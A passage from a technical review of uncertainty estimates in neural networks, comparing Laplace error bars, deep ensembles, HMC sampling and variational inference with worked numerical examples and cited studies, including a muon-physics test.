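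In the proton–proton fit, single minimisation runs also got stuck in different local minima, so Costantini and colleagues had to merge several runs with different starting points and keep the best fit for each replica. NNPDF sees a related effect in its own tests, where replicas that fit the same simulated data and differ only in their starting weights still give different results.

### Ensembles that differ only in their starting weights

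A deep ensemble measures only the scatter between its trained networks. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, interpret it as a rough approximation to the posterior, with an infinitely narrow spike at each network's best fit. This approximation ignores the width of the posterior around each solution, so the epistemic uncertainty can be far too small. They replace each spike with a Gaussian, which adds the average variance within the solutions to the variance between them. A Laplace error bar around one network measures the variance within that solution, which a deep ensemble leaves out, so there is no general reason for the error bar to equal the ensemble's spread.

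Theory can describe the variance between trained networks exactly when the networks are extremely wide. In the limit of infinite width, with a suitable scaling of the weights, each weight hardly moves during training, and the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) uses this limit to examine whether the trained networks are draws from a posterior.

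Two functions determine the answer. Before training, a randomly initialised network computes a random function f₀, and K(x, x′) is the covariance of its outputs at two inputs. The second function, Θ(x, x′), is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step that changes the output at x′ also changes the output at x. With a single training example (x₁, y₁) and squared error, training ends at

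f(x) = f₀(x) + a (y₁ − f₀(x₁)), where a = Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁).

The network corrects its error at x₁ completely and passes on a fraction a of the correction to x. Over many random starts, the variance of the prediction is

K(x, x) − 2a K(x, x₁) + a² K(x₁, x₁).

A Bayesian who uses K as the prior covariance and assumes no noise gets the same expression, but with a = K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁), the value that minimizes the variance. Θ is not proportional to K, so the ensemble uses a different value of a, and its spread is at least as large as this posterior's.

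One could instead take Θ as the prior covariance. Θ equals K plus a contribution from training the layers before the last, and that contribution adds to the posterior variance. The ensemble's spread lacks this addition because its starting functions vary only according to K, so it cannot exceed the spread of this second posterior. He and colleagues prove the same ordering for any number of training examples.

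Suppose, for illustration, that K gives each output a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 between x and x₁, and that the earlier layers add 1 to each variance and 0.2 to the covariance. The standard deviation at x is then 0.87 for the posterior based on K, 0.88 for the ensemble and 1.32 for the posterior based on Θ. For the same network and data, the ensemble's spread can therefore look about right compared with one Bayesian posterior and much too narrow compared with another.

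If only the last layer is trained, Θ and K are equal and the ensemble does sample a posterior. To get the same result when all layers are trained, He and colleagues add a fixed random function to each network, which supplies the missing variance. Randomised priors are a similar idea, but they do not correct for the difference between K and Θ. In very wide networks, an ordinary randomised-prior ensemble also falls between the two posteriors.

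He and colleagues tested the modification on 20 points from a noisy curve, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units each. The modified ensemble matched the exact posterior based on Θ, while standard ensembles were more confident away from the data. Among ensembles trained on handwritten digits and tested on a mixture of digits and unfamiliar images, the modified ones were much less likely to be confidently wrong, but their error on ordinary digits was about 0.2 percentage points higher. On colour photographs, there was no clear difference in how often confident predictions were wrong.

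When trained without regularisation, all these wide networks fit the training outcomes exactly, including the noise. A standard deep ensemble therefore has no spread at the training inputs, however noisy the measurements. In Deng and colleagues' sine-curve test, the ensembles showed minimal uncertainty near the data despite substantial noise, and they were overconfident compared with the exact posterior for infinitely wide networks.

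Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, reach a more negative conclusion with a different simplified model. Their networks have random, fixed hidden units, which outnumber the training examples, and training adjusts only the output weights, with little or no weight decay. They prove that, under mild conditions and without weight decay, the average of infinitely many such networks equals a single infinitely wide one. The ensemble's variance is therefore the average squared difference between the predictions of a finite-width network and the infinitely wide one, so it measures how much the prediction would change if the network were larger.

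If the random hidden units have Gaussian outputs, this variance also has a Bayesian reading. For N training examples and D hidden units, it is

v(x) × ‖f∞‖²/(D − N − 1),

where v(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process (a model in which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian), and ‖f∞‖² measures the size and roughness of the infinitely wide network's fit. The ensemble would then rank inputs from most to least certain exactly as the posterior does, but on the wrong scale. With 6 examples, going from 200 to 400 hidden units roughly halves the ensemble variance, while v(x) does not change.

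Even the ranking can be wrong for realistic hidden units. Dern and colleagues used 6 examples and 200 rectified-linear units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs, and found that the ensemble variance and the posterior variance had substantially different shapes across the input range. They also trained real networks and confirmed that ensembles predict much like larger single networks, but they compared ensemble variance with posterior variance only in the simplified model.

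The spread survives at infinite width in He and colleagues' analysis but vanishes in Dern and colleagues' because the two analyses start the output weights differently. He and colleagues start them at random, so every network begins with a different function and keeps part of it after training. Dern and colleagues in effect start them at zero, so the networks differ only through their random hidden units, and this difference averages out as the number of units grows. The size of a deep ensemble's error bar thus depends on how the programmer initialises the last layer, which most people choose to make training stable, not to express a belief about the answer.

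## Why the approximations fail where the data constrain little

Where the data constrain a network poorly, even an exact posterior can be wider than the spread of refits with weight decay. The Laplace approximation introduces further errors because it simplifies both the posterior and the network. Zhong and colleagues attributed the excess in the muon test to errors of this kind, arguing that the approximation behind the marginalisation becomes less accurate when the relative uncertainty is large. They are probably right, but an inaccurate error bar can also be too narrow, so a full explanation must include why the error bar was too wide in this test.

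The method treats the network as linear in its weights and the posterior as Gaussian. It drops part of the curvature and summarises a lopsided distribution of probabilities with two bars. The muon program also left the prior out of the error bar. Examples with one or two weights are enough to show the direction in which each of these steps can shift the result.

### A straight line in place of the network

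Let h again be the network's output before the sigmoid, and take a network with a single weight, h = tanh(wx). The linear rule multiplies the standard deviation of w by the slope of h with respect to w at the best fit ŵ. That slope is x(1 − tanh²(ŵx)). If w has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the results are:

| Best fit ŵ | Input x | Linear rule | Actual standard deviation of h |
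|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.26 |

In the first row, the plausible weights cover only the nearly straight middle part of the curve, and the rule works well. In the second row, the error bar is three times too wide. It is also impossible, because h always lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 1.

The third row has the opposite error. At ŵ = 1 the curve is almost flat, so the linear rule gives an error bar close to zero. But about 2% of the plausible weights are negative and send the output towards −1, and others are small enough to leave it well short of 1. The rule misses the effect of these weights because it uses only the slope at the best fit.

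The muon network had ten hidden units of this kind, and its logit was a weighted sum of their outputs plus a constant. Far enough from the data, the output of every unit with a nonzero input weight flattens out, and the linear rule then leaves out the uncertainty of that weight. Overestimates are more likely at moderate distances, for units whose input weights are small.

Unused hidden units can also cause under-estimates. Suppose a unit contributes v tanh(wx) to the logit and training has set both v and w to zero. Changing either weight alone has no effect, so the linear rule gives the unit an error bar of zero. But if the weights vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the unit's contribution at x = 5 has a standard deviation of 0.42. Linearisation alone therefore gives no reason to expect a one-sided excess.

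### A Gaussian in place of the posterior

The effect of the Gaussian shape is easiest to see without a network. Suppose a region contains n examples, k of them positive, and a single free logit describes their probability. With a flat prior on the logit, its exact posterior variance is ψ₁(k) + ψ₁(n − k), where ψ₁ is the trigamma function. The Laplace approximation gives 1/k + 1/(n − k). For an observed proportion of 0.20, the standard deviations are:

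| Positives | Relative uncertainty (small-error rule) | Laplace σ_h | Exact σ_h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 45 | 30% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 2 of 10 | 63% | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 1 of 5 | 89% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The Gaussian is too narrow here because the posterior has a long tail towards small probabilities. At a relative uncertainty of 30%, the error is only 2%.

The Laplace error bars agree even better with the spread of repeated experiments. If the true probability is 0.20, the proportion of positives among five examples has a standard deviation of √(0.16/5) = 0.179. The Laplace error bars, converted to probabilities, also average 0.179. So for a plain proportion, the method can match the spread of repeated fits even when the relative uncertainty is 89%. The muon excess must come from something this case lacks, such as a curved dependence on the weights or a prior.

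Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2021), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, give an example where the Gaussian shape causes serious errors. Their data come from a step function, with outcome 0 at negative x and 1 at positive x. The model's logit is 5 tanh(wx + b), where w and b are its only weights. Once w is large enough, making it larger hardly changes the fit, because the tanh has flattened out. A negative w reverses the step and contradicts nearly all the data. The posterior therefore falls steeply toward negative w and gradually toward large positive w.

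Immer and colleagues drew 100,000 HMC samples to map this posterior. The Laplace Gaussian is centred on the same best fit, but it is symmetric, so it extends into a region that the data rule out.

The size of the effect can be calculated in a simpler version with b = 0. This version has five negative examples at x = −1, five positive ones at x = 1, and a Gaussian prior on w with a standard deviation of 1. The best fit is w = 0.84, and the Laplace method with the Gauss-Newton matrix gives w a standard deviation of 0.56. About 7% of this Gaussian lies at negative w, compared with less than 0.01% of the exact posterior. The exact posterior also has a longer upper tail, with 8% of its probability above w = 2 compared with 2% for the Gaussian.

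The predicted probability of a positive at x = 1 then depends on whether the Gaussian's weights go into the actual network or the linearised one:

| Method | Average probability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian weights, actual network | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian weights, linearised network | 0.93 | 0.10 |

In the actual network, each negative w produces a reversed step, a confident but wrong prediction. These few samples pull down the average and account for most of the spread. The linearised network extrapolates linearly from the best fit, so the same weights cause smaller errors. Its standard deviation is still more than twice the exact one.

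If fresh data were collected at the same inputs, the outcomes here would not vary, so every refit would find w = 0.84. Compared with that zero spread, any posterior with a nonzero width is "too wide", and the Laplace approximation only adds to the difference.

In Immer and colleagues' example, the linearised predictions closely resembled those from HMC. On several standard classification data sets, they found that linearised predictions were much better than sampled ones, and at least as good as those of the best-fit network and of variational inference with independent weights.

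### The discarded part of the curvature

The width of the Gaussian depends on which curvature matrix the program uses. The Gauss-Newton matrix omits the term in which the network's second derivatives are weighted by the residuals. Immer and colleagues, like Faller and Martin, regard this matrix as the curvature matrix of the linearised network, and they recommend using that network for the predictions too.

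In the simplified step example, the Gauss-Newton curvature at the best fit is 3.2, of which the prior contributes 1. The full Hessian includes the term that Gauss-Newton omits, 1.1, which raises the curvature to 4.3 and lowers the standard deviation of w from 0.56 to 0.48. The exact posterior's standard deviation is 0.56, so the Gauss-Newton value is closer, but only by luck.

The omitted term is positive here because the prior keeps w below the value that best fits the data. In other networks the term can be negative, which makes the Gauss-Newton bar narrower than the bar from the full Hessian. With many examples and a good fit, the term matters little for the weights that the data determine, as in the calculation for replica fits.

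Training usually stops near the minimum instead of at it, so the curvature is computed slightly away from the best fit. Immer and colleagues address this by continuing the fit in the linearised model, whose loss has a single minimum and is easier to optimise. In small experiments, this sometimes improved the predictions, but it takes more computing time.

### Directions that the training data leave free

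A large network has many directions in weight space that hardly affect its predictions on the training data. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, trace the poor results of sampled weights to these directions. They begin with a network of two weights,

f(x) = w₁ ReLU(w₂x),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Doubling w₂ and halving w₁ leaves the function unchanged. The weight settings that give a particular function therefore form a curve, but a Gaussian can only spread along straight lines.

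Suppose that the best fit is w₁ = w₂ = 1 and that the data determine the product of the weights very well. Raising w₁ by t and lowering w₂ by t has no effect on the linearised network, which still predicts 1 at x = 1. The actual network predicts (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t² as long as w₂ is positive, so at t = 0.5 its prediction is 0.75.

The error has the same sign whether t is positive or negative, so it doesn't average out. If the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 along this direction, the actual network's prediction averages about 0.56 over the samples, even though the data fix the function at 1.

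Roy and colleagues show that this happens in general. Directions that have no effect on the linearised network's predictions at the training inputs keep the full variance of the prior. These directions do affect the actual network's predictions there, so those predictions become too uncertain.

If this explanation is right, the problem should shrink when there are fewer free directions. Roy and colleagues tested this by adding training data while keeping the number of weights constant, and the sampled predictions fit better. They report that the underfitting appears only in networks with more weights than the data can determine.

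The small network in Edeling and Coveney's sine-wave test had 2,701 weights. Each training example adds curvature in at most one new direction, so 50 examples leave at least 2,651 directions with no information from the data. Even 1,000 examples leave at least 1,701.

Small effects in many directions also add up. The variance of a linearised prediction is

σ_h² = Σⱼ gⱼ²/(λⱼ + α),

where gⱼ is the sensitivity of the prediction to direction j. If one direction gives the prediction a standard deviation of 0.1, it may seem negligible. A hundred independent directions of the same size give a standard deviation of 1.

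Edeling and Coveney added directions one at a time, starting with the largest curvature, until their 90% intervals contained at least 90% of held-out observations. With the ordinary posterior and sampled weights, they needed 31 directions for 50 training examples and 43 for 1,000. More data made the leading directions narrower, so reaching 90% coverage took more of the weakly determined ones. Those directions distorted the average prediction, so the posterior based on 1,000 examples fit worse than the one based on 50.

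Linearising the network removed the distortion but left the intervals too narrow. With 100 examples, intervals meant to have 95% coverage had only about 75%, even with 50 directions, the most that Edeling and Coveney allowed. They found a similar shortfall with a network of about a million weights on 1,030 measurements of concrete strength. The 90% intervals from 50 directions and sampled weights contained about 60% of the held-out observations.

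Part of these shortfalls probably comes from observation noise, which the intervals do not seem to include. But keeping only the leading directions also makes the error bar too narrow, while sending all the directions through the actual network can make it far too wide.

The muon program used the linearised network, so sampling cannot have caused its excess. It had only 41 weights for 50,000 examples, but the data may still have barely constrained some combinations of those weights. In the linearised network, such combinations would widen the error bar at unusual inputs. Where the training data constrain the prediction little, the prior implies a wide bar, so the width isn't a mistake.

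Free directions can also make the width of the Gaussian depend on which of several equivalent weight settings training happened to find. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) give the same function. With one observation at x = 1, noise of standard deviation 1 and a prior of the same width, the linearised error bar at x = 1 is 0.82 for the first setting and 0.90 for the second. With 100 observations, both are 0.10. Weight decay favours the balanced setting, (1, 1). Without it, the error bar depends on which setting training finds, but only where data are scarce.

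Roy and colleagues propose moving through weight space in many small steps, recomputing the curvature after each, so that the samples follow the curved families of equivalent weights. A single step gives the linearised Laplace method. In their experiments, using many steps consistently improved the fit and let them predict with the actual network. Repeating the curvature calculation loses some of the simplicity that makes the Laplace method attractive.

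### The prior that the muon program left out

Unlike these errors, omitting the prior reliably widens a linearised error bar. Zhong and colleagues' published formula and version 5.32 of the code both leave the prior out.

ROOT 5.30, the release after the 5.29 named in the paper, has the same omission. It already takes the square root of the variance correctly, so it could have produced the published agreement at small uncertainties. The omission persists in *TMVA MethodMLP.cxx* for ROOT 6.00. In the current file, Danielowski and colleagues still provide calculations of the matrix with and without the prior, and they include the prior by default. This evidence does not prove that Zhong and colleagues ran the 2011 test with the same code, but the link is closer than version 5.32 alone suggested.

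In the linear calculation for a single direction, an error bar without the prior was 1 + λ/h times the spread of refits with weight decay, where h is the precision from the data and λ is the precision from the prior. A real prediction depends on several directions at once, which makes the error bar's excess over the spread appear quite suddenly.

Suppose that a logit depends on two combinations of weights, and that the prior gives each a precision of 1. The data determine the first well, with a precision of 100, and the second badly, with a precision of 0.1. Let the sensitivity to the first combination be 1 and vary the sensitivity to the second:

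| Sensitivity to the second combination | Bar with prior | Bar without prior | Spread of refits with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.13 |

For rare outcomes, these numbers are also roughly the relative uncertainties of the probability. In the first row, the methods agree to within about 6%. In the second row, the bar without the prior is more than three times the spread of the refits. In the last row, it is seven times the spread, and even the correct bar is more than twice the spread.

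This resembles the muon result, with good agreement at small uncertainties and an excess at large ones. The program's automatic choice of prior strengths could add to the effect. It tends to assign a large prior strength to groups of weights that stay small, so training holds these weights close to zero. The error bar calculation omits that restraint, so any of these weights that the data leave undetermined count as almost free.

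This is the best available candidate explanation for an excess of this shape, but it works only if the 100 comparison networks also used weight decay, and Zhong and colleagues did not report whether they did. Without weight decay, the linear calculation gives the refits variances of 1/100 and 1/0.1 for the two combinations, and the refits' spread would equal the error bar without the prior in every row.

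### From the logit to a probability

The final step turns an error bar on the logit into one on a probability. The standard deviation of a probability is at most 1/2, and it reaches this limit only if half the values are 0 and half are 1. *Deep-Learning Jets with Uncertainties and More* shows the standard deviation levelling off at this limit as the spread of the logit grows. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the standard deviation is about 0.29.

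The small-error rule σ_p ≈ p(1 − p)σ_h ignores the fact that p must lie between 0 and 1. For p = 0.5 and σ_h = 4, it gives a standard deviation of 1, while the full distribution has a standard deviation of 0.40. Converting the two ends of the bar separately, as the muon program does, gives sides that average 0.48 in length. This removes most of the error and leaves an over-estimate of about 20%.

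For rarer outcomes, the remaining error can change sign. At p = 0.2 and σ_h = 1, the averaged bars give a relative uncertainty of 80%, compared with 68% from the full distribution. These are the figures from the muon comparison, where the two methods used different denominators. When p is very small, the probability is almost exactly proportional to eʰ, and the corresponding figures are

(e − e⁻¹)/2 = 118% for the bars,

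√(e − 1) = 131% for the full distribution.

The error bars are now too short. The difference is much larger if both methods divide by the best-fit probability (118% against 216%), because a few large probabilities dominate the standard deviation.

At σ_h = 0.3, the two figures for a very rare outcome are 30.5% and 30.7%, so the conversion makes almost no difference in the range where the muon test showed good agreement. Above that range, it can produce an apparent excess for a probability of 0.2 and a shortfall for a much smaller one, so it cannot explain a general tendency to over-estimate.

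### Errors that make the bar too narrow

A Gaussian around one solution also misses the other peaks of the posterior. Most of these peaks are copies of the same solution, so leaving them out doesn't affect the error bar. Swapping two hidden units, or reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit, leaves the function unchanged. A network with ten hidden units therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent arrangements of the same solution.

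Peaks that correspond to different functions do affect the error bar. Suppose two equally probable solutions predict 0.10 and 0.30 at a new input, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The full standard deviation is √(0.02² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.10, about five times what a Laplace approximation around either solution would give. Such disagreements are most likely where the data do not distinguish between the two functions, so this underestimate is largest in the same poorly constrained regions where other approximations can make the bar too wide.

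Variational inference with independent weights fails in a different place, the gap between two clusters of data. If the clusters are near x = −1 and x = 1, the error bar should widen between them, where no data constrain the function. That widening requires several weights to vary together, which the independence assumption rules out.

Three ReLU units are enough to see why. Consider the function

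b(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

The function equals 1 at x = 0 and falls to zero at x = ±1 and beyond, so adding any multiple of it changes the predictions only in the gap. If the data leave its height uncertain by 1, the error bar should be 1 in the middle and zero at the clusters. The posterior gives this error bar because the three output weights vary together under it, in the proportions 1, −2 and 1.

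If an approximation treats the weights as independent, they cannot vary together. If their standard deviations are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, the prediction's variance is eight times as large at x = 1 as in the middle of the gap. If the data limit the error bar at x = 1 to 0.1, the bar in the middle shrinks to 0.035 instead of widening to 1.

Other choices of widths don't solve the problem. With fixed input weights, each unit adds the variance of its output weight times the square of its ReLU output, and that square is a convex function of x. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the variance in the gap cannot exceed the larger of the variances at its two ends. A Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix has the same limitation, because it also treats the weights as independent.

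Immer and colleagues report that Foong and colleagues found in 2019 that the linearised Laplace method gives better uncertainties in the gaps between clusters of data than variational inference with independent weights. The Laplace method's full covariance matrix can represent changes in the weights that cancel out at the clusters but not between them.

Both jet studies treated the network weights as independent. This could have contributed to the slightly narrow Bayesian error bars in *Deep-Learning Jets with Uncertainties and More* at the calculated weight decay. However, neither study tested inputs in a gap between clusters of training data.

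## Comparisons with long-run sampling of the posterior

A mismatch between a Laplace error bar and the spread of retrained networks does not show which of the two is wrong. In the muon test, for instance, either the posterior itself or only its Gaussian approximation could have been wider than the spread. Distinguishing these cases requires the posterior without the Gaussian assumption, and long-run sampling comes closest to providing it.

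### How HMC works and what it costs

HMC treats the current weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over the surface M(w), the negative logarithm of the posterior. The computer gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for a fixed time in many small steps, and proposes the end point as the next sample. Exact motion would conserve the particle's energy, but the finite steps change it, so the computer accepts the proposal with probability min(1, e^(−ΔE)), where ΔE is the change in energy. If it rejects the proposal, it counts the old weights again. It then repeats the process with a new push. Over a long enough run, the particle visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Every small step needs the gradient over the whole training set, since random batches would bias the result.

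Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a 20-layer image classifier with 40,960 training photographs from CIFAR-10. They divided the work among 512 TPUs, Google's specialised chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step required a full pass through the photographs. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The three chains took about 61 million passes in total.

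The number of steps depends on the prior. Izmailov and colleagues simulate the particle's motion for a time πα/2, where α is the prior's standard deviation, because they argue that the prior tends to determine the scale of the posterior in large networks. If they are right, the data barely constrain most directions in weight space. In those directions, the linear calculation gives a posterior much wider than the spread of refits with weight decay.

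Nobody can prove that a chain has visited every important region. The usual check compares chains with different starting points using R̂, the variance of all the pooled samples divided by the average variance within a single chain. If each chain stays in its own region, the pooled variance is larger and R̂ rises above 1. For about 91% of the predicted class probabilities on test photographs, R̂ was below 1.1, so pooling the chains widened the standard deviation by less than 5%. Some weights had very large R̂, but this matters less for the predictions because many different weight settings give the same function.

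The check looks worse for unusual inputs. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) used the published samples to compute each chain's accuracy on artificially corrupted photographs. On some corruptions the chains differed by up to 8%, noticeably more than the samples within a chain did. One of the three chains did worse than the other two on every corruption tested. HMC is therefore least reliable as a reference for inputs about which the training data provide little information, where a reference would be most useful.

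### Fifty retrained networks against the samples

Izmailov and colleagues used two measures to compare HMC with methods that need less compute. Agreement is the share of test images for which both methods rank the same class first. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. A total variation of 0.10 means that, on average, 10 percentage points of probability would have to move between classes to make the predictions equal.

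| Method | Agreement | Total variation | Agreement, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Best mini-batch sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Variational inference, independent weights | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
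| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

Mini-batch samplers add noise to ordinary training steps so that the weights visited during the run approximately follow the posterior. They need much less computation than HMC, but their samples are biased.

The total variation between HMC's own chains gives a rough lower limit for the other methods. An ensemble of 50 networks removes about 65% of a single network's excess over that limit on ordinary photographs and 57% on corrupted ones. Variational inference removes 47% and 44%. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble also beat two simpler mini-batch samplers by total variation on ordinary photographs, but in their figures it is slightly worse, at 0.115 against 0.110 and 0.109.

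Both measures compare average predictions, whereas an error bar is a standard deviation. An average of 0.5 can come from networks that all predict 0.5 or from networks split evenly between 0 and 1. This matters here because for some test photographs the HMC samples switched between giving the correct class a probability near 1 and one near 0. The ensemble's average predictions were also more confident than HMC's. That could mean the ensemble's spread is too small, but a proper test would compare the two standard deviations for each photograph.

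These results date from 2021, and *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen et al., 2025) still described the experiment as the largest done with HMC on a Bayesian network. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute that sampling needs. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to ten times over the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that sets path lengths automatically, with predictions and uncertainties at least as good. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) extends the method to random batches of training data.

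Both train several networks in the ordinary way and then start a chain from each, as has become common. This avoids a long search for good weights, but it makes the samples a weaker check on deep ensembles. If the chains rarely leave the regions where they start, ordinary training determines how much each region counts.

### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that a deep ensemble is a good way to approximate marginalisation. They point out that the aim is an accurate integral over the weights, which doesn't require faithful samples from the posterior. Two weight settings from the same valley of the loss often give nearly the same function, so the second adds little to the average. A setting from another valley adds more, and retraining tends to find other valleys. They add that an ensemble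 behaves like a posterior as data accumulate, because all its members have the same architecture and end up with the same explanation of the data.

One comparison used a regression problem with one input, where 200 HMC chains gave a nearly exact answer. Between the clusters of data, the uncertainty from 50 retrained networks resembled HMC's, while variational inference with independent weights greatly underestimated it. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer to HMC, but drawing more samples from the variational approximation made almost no difference.

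D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, ran a similar test and got the opposite result for ordinary ensembles, which failed to capture the uncertainty between clusters. They recommend adding a training term that pushes the members apart, and show that a suitable term makes the ensemble converge to the posterior. In their test, pushing the members' functions apart worked better than pushing their weights apart. The two small examples need not contradict each other, since the theory of very wide networks already suggests that an ensemble's spread depends on how its starting weights are drawn.

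The large HMC experiment supports part of Wilson and Izmailov's case, because the ensemble was closer to the posterior than variational inference was on both ordinary and corrupted photographs. The experiment gives less support to their premise about valleys. A single HMC chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, yet on ordinary photographs one chain captured nearly as much variety in the predictions as three. With the same total computation, running two or three chains was only slightly better than running one. A single connected region can therefore contain very different functions. This suggests that a Gaussian around one solution, because of its shape, misses much of the variety even within that solution's region. The chains differed on corrupted photographs, so this conclusion may hold only for ordinary inputs.

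Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) take the opposing view in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*. They prove that, under an idealised form of gradient descent, the probability that a network ends in a particular minimum equals the share of starting weights that lead there, regardless of that minimum's posterior probability. They conclude that a deep ensemble is not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

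An ensemble's error bar can be too wide or too narrow. Suppose two solutions predict 0.10 and 0.30, and half of the starting weights lead to each. The standard deviation of a large ensemble is then 0.10. If the posterior gives one solution a probability of 99%, the standard deviation between solutions should be 0.2 × √(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.02, so the ensemble's error bar is five times too wide. If instead the solutions are equally probable under the posterior but training finds one of them only 1% of the time, the error bar is five times too narrow.

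Even so, Wild and colleagues found that correcting the ensemble made little practical difference. They compared ordinary ensembles with a version that adds the noise needed to sample a posterior and another that also makes the members repel each other. On eight regression data sets, each method had the best score on two or three. To explain this, they used a toy loss with 2,000 minima and an ensemble of only 20 members. All three methods started from the same points and left the members in the same minima, with 16 of the 20 members alone in theirs. The noise moved each member around its own minimum but almost never into another. With so few members, no method could estimate how much probability belongs to each minimum.

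Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, defend a third position. They show that an ensemble is an exact Bayesian average if the data may choose the prior. Take a prior that consists of equal spikes at the trained networks, and suppose that all of these networks fit the training data equally well, with likelihood c. Then

p(w|D) ∝ p(w) × c ∝ p(w),

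so the posterior equals the prior, and averaging over the ensemble is averaging over the posterior. They also prove that if the prior can have any form, maximising the evidence puts all of it on the best-fitting weights. MacKay used the same principle to choose the strength of a Gaussian prior, but here it has far more freedom.

This result hardly helps to judge an error bar, because a distribution concentrated on one best-fitting network satisfies the theorem equally well and gives zero epistemic uncertainty. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not identify which of the possible priors gives the best uncertainty, and that such priors may be too strong because they make Bayesian inference trivial. The theorem also applies only if every member reaches the highest possible likelihood, which networks trained with weight decay or early stopping generally do not.

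As they point out, their result does not contradict that of Wild and colleagues, who fix the prior before seeing the data. The disagreement is largely about whether a prior learned from the data should count as a prior. When comparing an ensemble with a Laplace error bar, the prior is already fixed, so the analysis by Wild and colleagues is the relevant one. An ensemble can come close to the posterior under that fixed prior, as it did on CIFAR-10, but it is not guaranteed to.

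### Giving every member a width of its own

Hoffmann and Elster proposed adding the posterior's width around each solution to the ensemble's spread. In their version, only the last layer's weights vary, and they prove that the added width shrinks to zero as the training data grows.

Jordahn and colleagues tested whether such widths improve predictions. They used two collections of photographs, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment and a set of molecules, and trained 30 networks for each combination of data set and architecture. They then formed ensembles of 2 to 20 members and gave each member a local posterior in one of three ways:

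- a Laplace approximation for the last layer;
- the same approximation reshaped by a flexible transformation, so that it need not be Gaussian;
- SWAG, which continues training at a constant step size and fits a Gaussian to the weights it passes through.

For each test, they ranked five methods by the average log probability each method gave to the correct outcomes, with 1 as the best rank. For single networks, SWAG had an average rank of 1.4 and the plain network 4.6. With 20 members, the plain ensemble had an average rank of 2.2, SWAG 3.1 and the last-layer Laplace approximation 3.4. Ensembles with local widths remained slightly better at recognising inputs from an unfamiliar source, but their predictions for ordinary inputs were worse.

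Drawing more samples did not remove the disadvantage. On the photographs, the score improved in nearly every case as Jordahn and colleagues shrank the local widths towards zero. But for SWAG on CIFAR-10, intermediate widths did best, especially with 5 or 10 members.

These results leave open whether the posterior has width around each solution. The score depends on the whole prediction, including noise in the outcomes, so it tests the epistemic part only indirectly. All three local approximations are also crude. Jordahn and colleagues suspect the tuning as well, because they adjusted each local posterior to make a single network predict well by itself. A width tuned this way may already compensate for the missing disagreement between solutions. Averaging 20 such networks would then count that disagreement twice and make the ensemble underconfident.

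### Predictions with several peaks

An error bar is a poor summary if the plausible predictions form separate groups. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, examined when this happens, using a model whose posterior they can compute exactly. They allow the weights before the last layer to take only a finite number of settings and give the last layer a Gaussian prior. For each setting, the rest of the problem is linear regression, so the predictive distribution is a weighted sum of Gaussians:

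p(y|x,D) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(y; mⱼ(x), sⱼ²(x)).

The weight πⱼ is the posterior probability of setting j, while mⱼ and sⱼ² are the mean and variance of the prediction for that setting. A last-layer Laplace error bar keeps only one term of this sum, so it leaves out the variance of the means mⱼ, which measures how much the settings' predictions disagree.

In one experiment, Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 random settings for a network with one hidden layer. Many of the resulting distributions had several peaks. With ten inputs, up to 98% of the settings contributed noticeably. With 100 or 1,000 inputs, one setting often dominated when the number of training examples was close to the number of hidden units. But 200,000 draws cover very little of such a large space, so one setting may dominate only because the draws missed other good ones.

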